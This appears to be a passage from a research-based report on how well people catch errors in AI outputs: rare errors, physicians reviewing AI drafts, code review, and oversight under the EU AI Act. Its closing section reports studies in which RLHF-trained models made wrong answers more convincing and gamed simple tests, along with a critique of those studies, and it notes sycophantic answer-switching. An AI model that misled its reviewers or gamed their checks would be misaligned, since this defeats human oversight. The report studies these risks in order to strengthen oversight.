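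Overreliance is harder to distinguish from the prevalence effect, because accepting more outputs also lowers both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. But overreliance requires an AI answer, and the people who searched for tools had none. To separate the two, a company could hide the model's label from some reviewers and give some reviewers a batch with more errors. Overreliance is part of the problem if detection rises when the label is hidden, and the prevalence effect is part of it if detection rises when errors are more common.

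People don't always miss more of a category when it is rare. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) had 226 people sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Participants classified 62% of the smooth galaxies correctly when these made up 90% of the images, 72% when they made up half and 79% when they made up 10%. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after many identical answers. Accuracy did not decline over the 150 images, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation.

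These people received no feedback on their answers, which may explain the difference. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, tested 25 novices and 21 medical professionals on images of white blood cells. Blasts are abnormal cells that often indicate blood cancer. When the share of blasts fell from 50% to 20%, both groups adopted a stricter threshold for calling a cell a blast if they learned after each image whether they were right, though the professionals' threshold moved less. Without feedback, neither group's threshold changed reliably.

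People can learn how rare the targets are from feedback or in other ways. The professionals who began without feedback were already strict, perhaps because they were used to seeing few abnormal cells. The complaint reviewer doesn't learn the right answer after each item, but if she knows that the model is usually right, she has much the same information.

### Better systems and harder errors

Suppose a company reviews all 10,000 of a system's outputs, and its reviewers miss errors at the rates Wolfe and colleagues found when people searched for tools. If 10% of the outputs are wrong, the reviewers miss 160 of the 1,000 errors. If an improved system makes only 100 errors, they miss 30. The finished work then contains far fewer errors than before, but almost twice the 16 the company would expect if the reviewers still missed 16%.

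This calculation assumes that the remaining errors are as easy to see as the earlier ones. A better system is likely to eliminate obvious errors first, so sensitivity may fall while the threshold rises. Lower sensitivity also makes a clean sample weaker evidence that the outputs are correct.

### Blood cells and majority votes

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied whether combining several people's answers solves the problem of missed rare items. They first reanalyzed two experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into blasts and other cells. The students knew the share of blasts in each block of images and received no feedback after the practice rounds. When 10% of the images showed blasts, the average student missed 51.1% of the blasts.

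Epping and colleagues then took the majority verdict of seven randomly chosen answers to each image. In most conditions, this reduced both misses and false alarms. When only 10% of the images showed blasts, however, the majority missed more of them than the average student did. To see why, suppose three people each detect a target with probability *d*, independently of one another. The majority detects it if all three do or exactly two do, which has probability

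$$d^3 + 3d^2(1-d).$$

For *d* = 60%, three voters detect 65% of targets, so voting helps. For *d* = 48.9%, the students' average, three voters detect 48.4% and seven detect 47.6%. For *d* = 27%, three voters detect only 18%. A majority vote strengthens the more common answer, and when most people have become too strict, that answer is wrong for rare targets.

The second part of the study was a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an app on which users compete for small prizes by labeling medical images. Two of the researchers are affiliated with Centaur Labs, which runs the app. A third of the images each user saw came from a separate set with known answers, and users received feedback only on these. Blasts appeared in 20% of the feedback images for half the groups and in 50% for the other half. In every group, 20% of the unlabeled images showed blasts. Some users answered yes or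 no, while others used a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast.

With balanced feedback images, users missed fewer blasts among the unlabeled images but raised more false alarms. The unlabeled images had not changed, so the feedback alone shifted the users' thresholds.

Epping and colleagues also corrected the probabilities after the fact. They used the images with known answers to fit a curve that converts a stated probability *r* into a corrected one, *r′*:

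$$\ln\frac{r'}{1-r'} = \alpha\ln\frac{r}{1-r} + \beta.$$

The number *β* raises or lowers all the probabilities, and *α* pushes them toward or away from the extremes. For example, with *α* = 3 and *β* = 2.96, a probability of 35% becomes 75%, and 10% becomes 3%. In one set of crowd labels, about three quarters of the images with an average probability between 29% and 43% showed blasts. The crowd had noticed something unusual about these images, but a 50% cutoff counted them all as normal.

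The researchers corrected each person's answers first, then averaged nine people's answers to each image and corrected the averages. These are the results when 20% of the feedback images showed blasts:

| Answers used | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, corrected | 58% | about 3% |
| Nine people, yes or no | 28% | under 3% |
| Nine people, corrected individually | about 55% | under 3% |
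| Nine people, also corrected as a crowd | about 9% | about 3% |

Correcting individuals' answers raised the miss rate, perhaps because each person had seen too few images with known answers to fit the curve well. Correcting the crowd's averages lowered it to about 9%. The users in this group got feedback on images with the same low share of blasts as the rest, so the result did not depend on balanced feedback. Image classifiers trained on the different sets of labels mostly showed the same differences in misses and false alarms.

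### From cells to text

The cell experiments are good evidence that people change their threshold when they expect few targets, and that adding more people with the same expectation doesn't necessarily help. Neither finding seems specific to cells, but the size of the effect may differ for complaint labels. Users chose between only two classes, and at least 20% of the field experiment's images showed blasts, ten times the share of wrong complaint labels. No one saw an AI system's answer, so the results don't show how rarity and overreliance combine.

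Text also differs from an ambiguous cell, which stays ambiguous however long the reviewer looks at it, because the word "didn't" in the cancelled-plan complaint settles the matter once she notices it. Many misses in text may therefore come from stopping too soon, and recalibration can't fix those. A hurried reviewer who overlooks the word may give the wrong label a 1% chance of being wrong, the same as she gives hundreds of correct labels, and recalibration would change all of those estimates by the same amount.

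It might work better for labels that require judgment, such as whether an issue is the customer's main complaint. Reviewers could state how likely each label is to be wrong, and the company could check whether labels given a 20% chance of being wrong are wrong more often than that.

### Seeding known errors

A company can make errors less rare by planting some. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments in which Wolfe's group tried several remedies for the prevalence effect, such as forcing people to respond more slowly. Only short bursts of images with many targets and feedback increased detection. In that experiment, as Chen and Howe describe it, people searched 1,000 images of luggage with targets in 2% of them. Between these, they searched ten blocks of 40 images with targets in half of the images. They then missed targets no more often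 at 2% than at 50%, but they raised more false alarms.

Chen and Howe tested whether seeding could replace double reading in breast screening. In one condition, two people searched every image, and a third settled their disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image, and the searchers spent the time saved on extra images that all contained a target. Real targets appeared in 4% of the ordinary images, but the extra images raised the overall share of images with targets to 44%. The searchers knew about the extra images and received feedback on them.

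Searchers who saw the seeded targets probably found more of the real ones. But in the experiment with more realistic images, false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial. At a false alarm rate of about 20%, the complaint reviewer would raise about 59 false alarms in 300 items. A colleague who can reject each one in a minute could cope with this, but a clinic that has to call healthy women back for more tests may not be able to.

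The seeded errors must also resemble the real ones. Chen and Howe cite an experiment in which frequent tools of one kind helped people find a rare tool, but frequent water bottles did not help them find a rare gun. Random words inserted into translations, like those Kocmi and colleagues used, may therefore do little to make annotators look for subtle mistranslations.

Seeding also lets the company measure the detection rate, which it needs to correct its error estimate for missed errors. To estimate a detection rate *d* to within a margin *e* with 95% confidence, it needs about

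$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, d(1-d)}{e^2}$$

seeded errors. For a rate of 60% and a margin of ten percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.24/0.01, or about 92. A margin of five points would require about 369. If the reviewer catches 55 of the 92, the company can conclude that she detects between roughly 50% and 70% of errors like these.

But adding 92 seeded errors to 300 complaints raises the share of wrong labels from 2% to 25%, so the reviewer may flag labels more readily and catch a larger share of the errors than she normally would. The company could instead add three to each batch of 300, which keeps the share of wrong labels at about 3%, and combine the results of 31 batches. Epping and colleagues recommend using one set of known items for measurement, with the same share of targets as in real work, and another for feedback, with more targets. In either case, the company has to remove the seeded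 errors before it uses the batch or calculates its error rate.

### Feedback on which items?

Telling people the correct answer after each case can help them learn when to trust an AI system. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 studies in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and found that only ten had conditions with this kind of feedback. The typical study had a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice or feedback, so people had little chance to learn where the system was weak.

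Berger and colleagues, like the meta-analysis, compared the combination with the better of the two alone. In conditions with explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31 standardized units. With both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. The difference between these conditions was large (0.60), but only 24 results came from conditions with both. No study varied feedback within an experiment, so studies with feedback may have had better results for other reasons. The results also measured overall performance, which can improve while people catch fewer errors.

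Feedback looks much less helpful in the research on rare targets. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial increased the shift toward a stricter threshold by about one standardized unit. If 98% of labels are correct, a reviewer who accepts nearly everything will keep hearing that she was right. The effect can also persist. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, people who had worked with feedback at low prevalence kept their strict threshold in the next block, even though half of its first 120 images showed blasts and the feedback had stopped.

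The two sets of findings are compatible if the effect of feedback depends on which items it covers. In the field experiment, feedback on a balanced set of images made users less strict, and a company could give the same kind of feedback by seeding errors. Feedback on ordinary items is hard to give in any case, because the company doesn't know the right answers. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who check identity documents, notes that nobody would need the screener if the truth were already known.

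A company may also give misleading feedback without meaning to. Suppose a colleague checks the complaint reviewer's flags and tells her that, out of about 18, 15 were false alarms and three or four were real errors. She never hears about the two or three errors she missed, because nobody checked the labels she accepted. This feedback would teach her to flag less, unless the colleague also checks some of those labels or the company includes seeded errors.

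### Judging before the AI's answer appears

A reviewer who categorizes each complaint before seeing the model's choice doesn't have to search for rare errors, because software can find where the two disagree. Suppose the model mislabels one complaint in 50, while the reviewer chooses the right category for 95% of complaints and rarely makes the same mistake as the model. In a sample of 300, she will disagree with about six wrong labels and 15 correct ones. The model is wrong in almost three in ten of these disagreements, so she has less reason to assume that it is right when she takes a second look.

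This argument is only a prediction, because none of the experiments tested whether judging first reduces the prevalence effect. There is better evidence that judging first reduces the influence of the AI's answer. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, crowdworkers agreed with GPT-4 far less often when they hadn't seen its labels, and Pesenti and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which seeing a model's prediction anchored people's judgments. Hiding the rationale at first would also keep her from reading the complaint with the model's argument in mind.

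Reviewers can still miss errors in rare categories. A reviewer who hardly ever sees a report of a dangerous product may file one under general feedback, and if the model has done the same, the software will record agreement. It will also record agreement if she and the model both misread the cancelled-plan complaint as a double charge.

How long it takes a reviewer to produce her own answer before seeing the AI's depends on the task. Choosing a category for a two-sentence complaint should take little longer than checking one. Translating a document before looking at the machine's translation would mean doing the whole job again. Before opening a long output, the reviewer could instead write down a few facts that it must contain.

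### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each detect 60% of wrong labels and their misses are independent, together they will detect 84% (1 − 0.4²). If each has a 5% false alarm rate, together they will also flag almost 10% of the correct labels. A company that acts on either reviewer's flag avoids the weakness of a majority vote but has more false alarms to check.

Misses are rarely independent, however. Chen and Howe cite an earlier finding that when one of two searchers misses a rare target, the other tends to miss it too. In the earlier example, a reviewer catches 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones, and each kind makes up half the total. Two reviewers together catch 99% of the obvious errors and 51% of the subtle ones, or 75% overall, instead of the 84% expected if misses were independent. If both also know that errors are rare and become stricter about what they flag,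 the figure will be lower still.

*Errors in visual search* found that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random but tend to miss the same hard-to-see targets repeatedly. A second look, even by the same person, should therefore catch many of the obvious errors missed the first time. To catch subtle errors, the second reviewer needs a different method from the first, such as reading the complaint without the model's label or checking every negation.

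A second reviewer could also spend the time checking additional items. Two reviewers who both check the same 300 complaints would catch about 4.5 of the six errors. If they divided 600 complaints between them, they would catch about 7.2 of 12 errors. Dividing the work is better when the aim is to correct as many labels as possible. Checking the same items makes more sense when a single missed error could do serious harm, as with the reports of dangerous products.

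## Review under professional workloads

The experiments on rationales mostly tested students and crowdworkers, who had little at stake beyond a small payment. A doctor who approves an AI-drafted reply knows the subject and is responsible for what the patient reads, but she is also busy. Primary care physicians receive almost 50 patient messages a day, according to Biro and Ratwani in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*.

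### Errors in a doctor's inbox

Biro, Ratwani and their colleagues at MedStar Health, an American hospital system, gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four drafts contained errors: a typographical mistake, outdated vaccination advice, a misstatement of how urgent the risk of a blood clot was, and a failure to address possible diabetic ketoacidosis, which needs urgent treatment. The researchers checked whether the physicians removed the errors before "sending" the replies. The physicians missed about two thirds of them, and only one physician dealt with all four.

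At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, according to *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, PcMED Project's summary of a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. Together, the physicians missed about two thirds of their 80 chances to catch an error, or about 53. Since 13 misses per error already makes 52, they must have missed the possible ketoacidosis about as often as the typographical mistake. A doctor might notice a typographical mistake and leave it alone, but that can hardly explain the other misses.

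The physicians' detection rate of one third is lower than the roughly 41% that Irons and colleagues' crowdworkers achieved with only an explanation to help them. But the tasks were very different, because the crowdworkers knew they were judging an answer, while the physicians were editing replies to patients and had to recognize outdated advice from their own knowledge. Four errors are also too few to show how well physicians would detect other kinds.

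In a survey, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 80% that they reduced cognitive workload and 75% that they were safe to use. Their approval is poor evidence that they would catch the errors in the drafts.

Biro and Ratwani suggest several explanations from earlier research, including automation bias and the tendency to be less critical of a draft that matches one's expectations. The experiment didn't test any of these. They also suggest that software could highlight critical parts of a draft, such as medication names. Highlighting might have helped with the vaccination advice, but it couldn't have drawn attention to ketoacidosis in a draft that never mentions it.

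No patient's health depended on these replies, so doctors may be more careful in practice. But more than a fifth of the drafts contained an error, and if errors are rarer in a real inbox, the prevalence effect could make doctors miss a larger share of them.

Physicians in an emergency department did better at catching an error. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes that found one invented statement, about a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians worked from that draft, and all but the least experienced removed the statement. The audit also found six omissions. When the same physicians wrote notes for those cases by hand, 21 of the 36 notes left out the same item, so the researchers think most of the omitted details were unimportant. The invented procedure shows that physicians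 don't simply approve whatever a draft contains, but one example isn't enough to establish a detection rate.

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, an older study with a larger sample, counted errors in the software's text, again after a professional transcriptionist had corrected it, and again after the physician had signed it. In 75 discharge summaries and 83 office notes, errors in clinical information fell from 925 to 82 after the transcriptionist's work and to 58 after the physician's. The transcriptionists removed 91% of the errors they received and the physicians 29%. These are net figures, since either could have added errors, and the physicians received only the errors that the transcriptionists had left. Still, the people whose job was to correct the text removed most of the errors.

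### Time spent on editing

Doctors also have to check the consultation notes that AI scribes draft. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) tested two commercial scribes in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*. They turned 11 real consultations into scripts, which medical residents read aloud with researchers playing the patients. Two residents read each script for each product, producing 44 draft notes.

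The residents found 127 errors in 31 of the notes. Of these, 88 were omissions, 19 were irrelevant or misplaced text, 10 were additions, and 10 were wrong statements. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. These figures count only the errors that the residents found, so they don't show what share of all errors the residents caught. The true number may be higher, especially for omissions, because a doctor has to remember what the patient said to notice that it is missing. The researchers point out that this would be harder for a doctor who reviews her notes after seeing several more patients.

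Biro and Ratwani report that in their team's simulation test of AI scribes, physicians took almost four and a half minutes to correct each note and rated the effort as moderate. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend about an hour and a half editing. The time saved depends on how long she would have taken to write the notes herself.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, an announcement of research presented in July 2026, states that physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts of patient messages than it would take to write the replies themselves. But the researchers didn't time anyone, and the announcement leaves measuring doctors' editing time to future work.

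*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely AI drafts match replies written by clinicians. A language model checks each sentence of the clinician's reply for matching content in the draft. Unmatched content in the reply counts as an addition the clinician would have to make, and unmatched content in the draft counts as a deletion. The researchers combine the two into an F1 score. The best systems scored 0.25 to 0.26, which the researchers interpret as a reduction of about a quarter in the clinician's edits.

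One clinician's reply scored only 0.24 when the researchers used it as a draft for another clinician. Much of the measured "editing" therefore reflects differences between competent people, and a busy doctor might send a draft that she wouldn't have written. The score also doesn't distinguish a dangerous error from an unnecessary sentence, so it doesn't measure how many errors doctors would catch.

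The paper's data on the content of replies are more useful for planning a review. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but models without special prompting or training did so in only 2%. The models gave a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. In an example from the announcement, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer who only checks whether each sentence in the draft is reasonable could fail to notice that this question is missing.

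Hospitals that have tried AI-drafted replies to patient messages report inconsistent time savings. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used, though many felt that the drafts reduced their burden. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts shortened response times by about 20 seconds, or 7%, in a New York University study, but that reviewing and editing them might offset the gain.

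### Code review at three times the volume

Software companies keep records of who reviewed what, so changes in review are easier to see. A developer who wants to change shared code usually submits a pull request, which colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before someone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

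The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The number of active developers also grew, so total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

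Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of where the extra work went:

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. This pattern is what one would expect if each reviewer had a fixed amount of time for careful review, but it doesn't prove that reviewers stopped looking, because they may read a pull request carefully and approve it without comment.

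Reviewers didn't single out AI-written code for less attention. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labeled AI-written received about 9% more human comments after the mandate and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. They were no less likely to receive a human review. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the label, so the general decline in review affected mostly AI-written code.

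Evidence from other projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people across 224 organizations reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by people with AI were closed without an explicit review. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five coding agents it examined received more comments on average than those from people. Some of the disagreement may be due to the projects' different rules about who may merge code and when a review is necessary.

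### What a flat revert rate can hide

At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change declined slightly. If reviewers had been letting more errors through, that share might have risen. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed fairly stable, falling from 91% to 85%, but this is weak evidence about quality, since a more lenient review would let more code through.

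A revert requires a chain of events. A pull request must contain an error, the reviewer must miss it, and someone must later notice the problem and decide to undo the change. Let *p* be the share of pull requests with a serious error, *d* the share of those errors that review catches, and *v* the share of escaped errors that lead to a revert. Then

$$\text{revert rate} = p(1-d)v.$$

Very different situations can produce the same rate, as these invented figures show:

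| | Contain an error (*p*) | Caught in review (*d*) | Later reverted (*v*) | Revert rate | Merged with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 60% | 25% | 1% | 4% |
| Weaker review, fewer reverts per error | 10% | 20% | 12.5% | 1% | 8% |
| Weaker review, better code | 5% | 20% | 25% | 1% | 4% |

The last column is a share of all pull requests submitted. If the company goes from 1,000 to 3,100 submissions, the number merged with an error rises from 40 to 248 in the second case and to 124 in the third, although the revert rate stays the same.

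*v* might fall for ordinary reasons. Developers may correct a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and the newest code has had less time to fail. According to He and colleagues' estimates, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but they couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new ones. They found no sign that developers were especially likely to submit a bug fix within 7 or 14 days of merging their AI-written code, though this check would miss problems that a colleague repaired or that appeared a month later.

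A flat rate could also mean that review had never caught many errors, in which case weakening it would change little. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. To find out whether review still catches errors, the company would have to measure the detection rate directly, for example by seeding errors.

### What an organization must supply

Catching an error is useful only if someone acts on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into monitoring and intervention, and warns that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so.

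Reviewers need enough time. Reading 300 complaints at two minutes each takes ten hours. If the company allows five hours, the reviewer has to skip items or read each one faster, and the company's records may show 300 completed checks either way. Managers can also discourage careful work without meaning to. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs. A target for merged pull requests has much the same effect, because every rejection counts against it.

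A reviewer must also have the authority to reject an output. If the complaint reviewer needs a supervisor's approval for each correction, she will probably stop raising doubtful cases. Authority can be unclear even when a company formally assigns it. Gaube and colleagues tried a template for documenting oversight on a hiring system and found that two people officially shared oversight, so each might have left a problem to the other.

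Correcting one item doesn't stop the error from recurring, so reviewers need a way to reach whoever can fix the cause. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns and changes the system. A radiologist, for example, can correct an AI-generated report and tell a clinical safety officer about the pattern of errors, and the officer can have the hospital suspend the tool for the affected cases. The complaint reviewer would need to tell the person who maintains the model's instructions that the model keeps misreading denials, and that person would need time to change the instructions.

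Finally, the company needs a rule for when a bad sample stops the whole batch. It should decide on the rule before the review, because a manager with a deadline can always find reasons why this week's errors don't count. Suppose the company stops a batch if the reviewer finds eight or more confirmed errors in a random sample of 300. The chance of stopping depends on how many labels are wrong and how many of the errors she detects:

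| Wrong labels in the batch | Stopped if she detects 60% | Stopped if she detects 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 4% | 43% | 3% |
| 6% | 85% | 18% |

When the reviewer catches 60% of wrong labels, the rule rarely stops a good batch and usually stops one with 6% wrong labels. But if time pressure halves her detection rate, more than four in five of those batches pass. A batch with 4% wrong labels would also pass more often than not, even though the company's limit is 3%. A lower threshold would stop more such batches, along with more good ones, and a larger sample would better distinguish good batches from bad.

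Someone also has to be responsible for acting on the results of the spot check. The company might have the model relabel the batch, pay for a full review or return the complaints to human staff. If none of these is possible before the labels are due, the batch will probably go out whatever the sample shows.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems used in critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*). A tool that only sorts customer complaints would probably not count as high-risk.

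Providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the organization that uses it.

The people assigned to oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

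- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

A stricter rule applies to some systems that identify people. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

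These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

The requirement about automation bias is that overseers be aware of it, which is easier to achieve than a high detection rate. A hospital could explain the bias to its doctors in an hour of training. The MedStar physicians missed most of the errors in the drafts, and their study didn't test whether such training would have helped. But the list also includes monitoring the system for anomalies, and a doctor who misses two thirds of the errors is hardly doing that effectively, however well she understands the bias.

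### Checklists and tests

Langer and colleagues describe two ways of checking whether an organization complies. In the first, an auditor with a checklist would ask, for example, whether overseers have been trained on the system's limits and told about automation bias, and whether the system has a stop button. In the second, an empirical test, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed bad outputs and overrode them correctly.

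The case for checklists is mainly practical. Auditors already use them for other legal requirements, they cost little, and a small business without a compliance department can understand what it has to do. Langer and colleagues note that without clear standards, companies can't be sure whether they comply, and almost any arrangement could pass as adequate after the fact. A checklist can also cover things that a short test would miss. Doctors who do well in a quiet session might still have no time to review drafts on a normal Monday, or no authority to suspend the tool.

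An organization can meet every requirement on a checklist and still have reviewers who miss most errors. The physicians in the MedStar experiment were qualified and free to edit or replace every draft, so they would have met several sensible requirements. Only the test with known errors showed how few they caught. Longer checklists don't solve this problem, and Langer and colleagues point out that one could keep adding items indefinitely, from the skills an overseer needs to the maximum length of a shift.

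Testing is more convincing but harder to do well. Langer and colleagues say it requires expertise in user studies, and that results from one setting may not apply to another. For some requirements, such as fairness, people may not agree on which outputs are wrong. An organization would also have to decide when to repeat the test, for instance after each system update or change of staff.

How much data a study needs depends heavily on its question. The MedStar experiment needed only 20 physicians and 18 messages to show that detection was poor. With 80 chances to catch an error, the standard error of the detection rate is about five percentage points if the judgments are independent, so a true rate of 60% would be very unlikely. To have an 80% chance of showing that a new screen raises detection from a third to a half, however, researchers would need about 130 judgments of erroneous drafts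 for each screen, and more if some errors are much easier to spot than others.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by running an empirical test when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough answer. The MedStar result is a reason to test sooner, because a checklist can give a clear answer about training and stop buttons while leaving the detection rate unknown. A hospital could use the checklist to confirm that doctors have the time and authority to reject drafts, and a small test with known errors to find out whether they notice them. It would need new test drafts whenever it changed the model, since a new model may make different mistakes.

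## What spot-checking cannot detect

Time, authority and regular tests with known errors help reviewers catch errors they can recognize. But reviewers would not recognize some errors however long they looked, and other errors are not visible in any single item. A bigger sample helps with very rare errors but does little for most of the problems below.

### Work beyond the reviewer's competence

Suppose a company uses a language model to translate its replies to customers into Polish, and the reviewer doesn't read Polish. She can check that the names, dates and amounts match the English and that no paragraph is missing, but she can't tell whether a reply promises a refund or refuses one. When she looks for errors of meaning, she can judge only whether the text looks professional, so she will flag about the same share of correct translations as wrong ones.

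If a reviewer can't tell mistranslations from correct translations, she flags both at the same rate, so her marks don't measure the error rate. She would flag about the same share of a batch with 2% mistranslations as of a batch with 40%, and a larger sample wouldn't help.

An analyst may understand every sentence of a statistical report without knowing when its method is valid. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study were in a similar position with the engineering entrance problems. When they saw only the AI's answers, they rejected 46% of the wrong ones and 40% of the correct ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

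A reviewer who doesn't know enough to judge an answer may ask the model whether it is sure. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may change its answer when challenged, even if the person is mistaken. The researchers suggest that models learn in training to treat a request to reconsider as a sign that the first answer was wrong, though they couldn't examine the models' internals. If a model changes its answer whether or not it was right, the reviewer can't infer from the change that the original answer was wrong.

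The best remedy is to test reviewers with known errors of the kind that matter. Someone competent has to create those errors, so a company with no Polish speaker must hire one at least for the test. A checkable rationale can also extend what a reviewer can judge, as the factors of 10,403 did. For the letters, an independent translator could translate a sample back into English for the reviewer to compare the two English versions, although the translator may smooth over an error without noticing it.

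### Training on human approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers adjust the language model to score well on those predictions. If the raters overlook certain errors, training does little to discourage them.

Training a model on reviewers' judgments can lower a reviewer's detection rate even if the model never becomes more persuasive. Suppose a model makes 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and a reviewer catches 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones. Suppose training on the judgments of similar reviewers then removes 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones. The number of errors halves, but her detection rate falls from 60% to 36%, because 90 of the remaining 100 errors are subtle. If she then finds no errors in 300 items,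 the upper bound on the error rate is 2.8%, compared with 1.7% at her earlier detection rate.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF also makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, the model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

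For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site and one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The detection rates below cover the problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

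| Task and reward | Change in approval | Detection rate before | Detection rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The correctness of the model's answers barely changed. People spent about as much time on each answer as before, so less effort doesn't explain the drop in their accuracy. After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its fabricated evidence was more convincing. Its programs were also less readable, and some passed every test the students wrote but failed the full set. Wen and colleagues note that developers usually notice a bad model by spot-checking a few examples, and warn that this may fail when the errors mislead the developers too.

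This evidence is now much weaker than it first appeared. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code, which they think may explain much of the findings. The bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The other results have been neither confirmed nor refuted, but the table is a poor guide to any current system.

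Another weakness of the question task is that its passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, which is too long to read carefully in three minutes. Even before the training, people misjudged more than 40% of the answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were near the limit of what they could judge, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

Later work supports the general concern more than it supports those numbers. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis, calls the experiment compelling but relies on its results without testing them independently. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes conditions under which preference data can make the reward favor agreement and so change a model's behavior. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), an analysis of Anthropic's preference data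 found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Zhu and colleagues also found that preference training made wrong answers harder to catch, though most of their raters were models.

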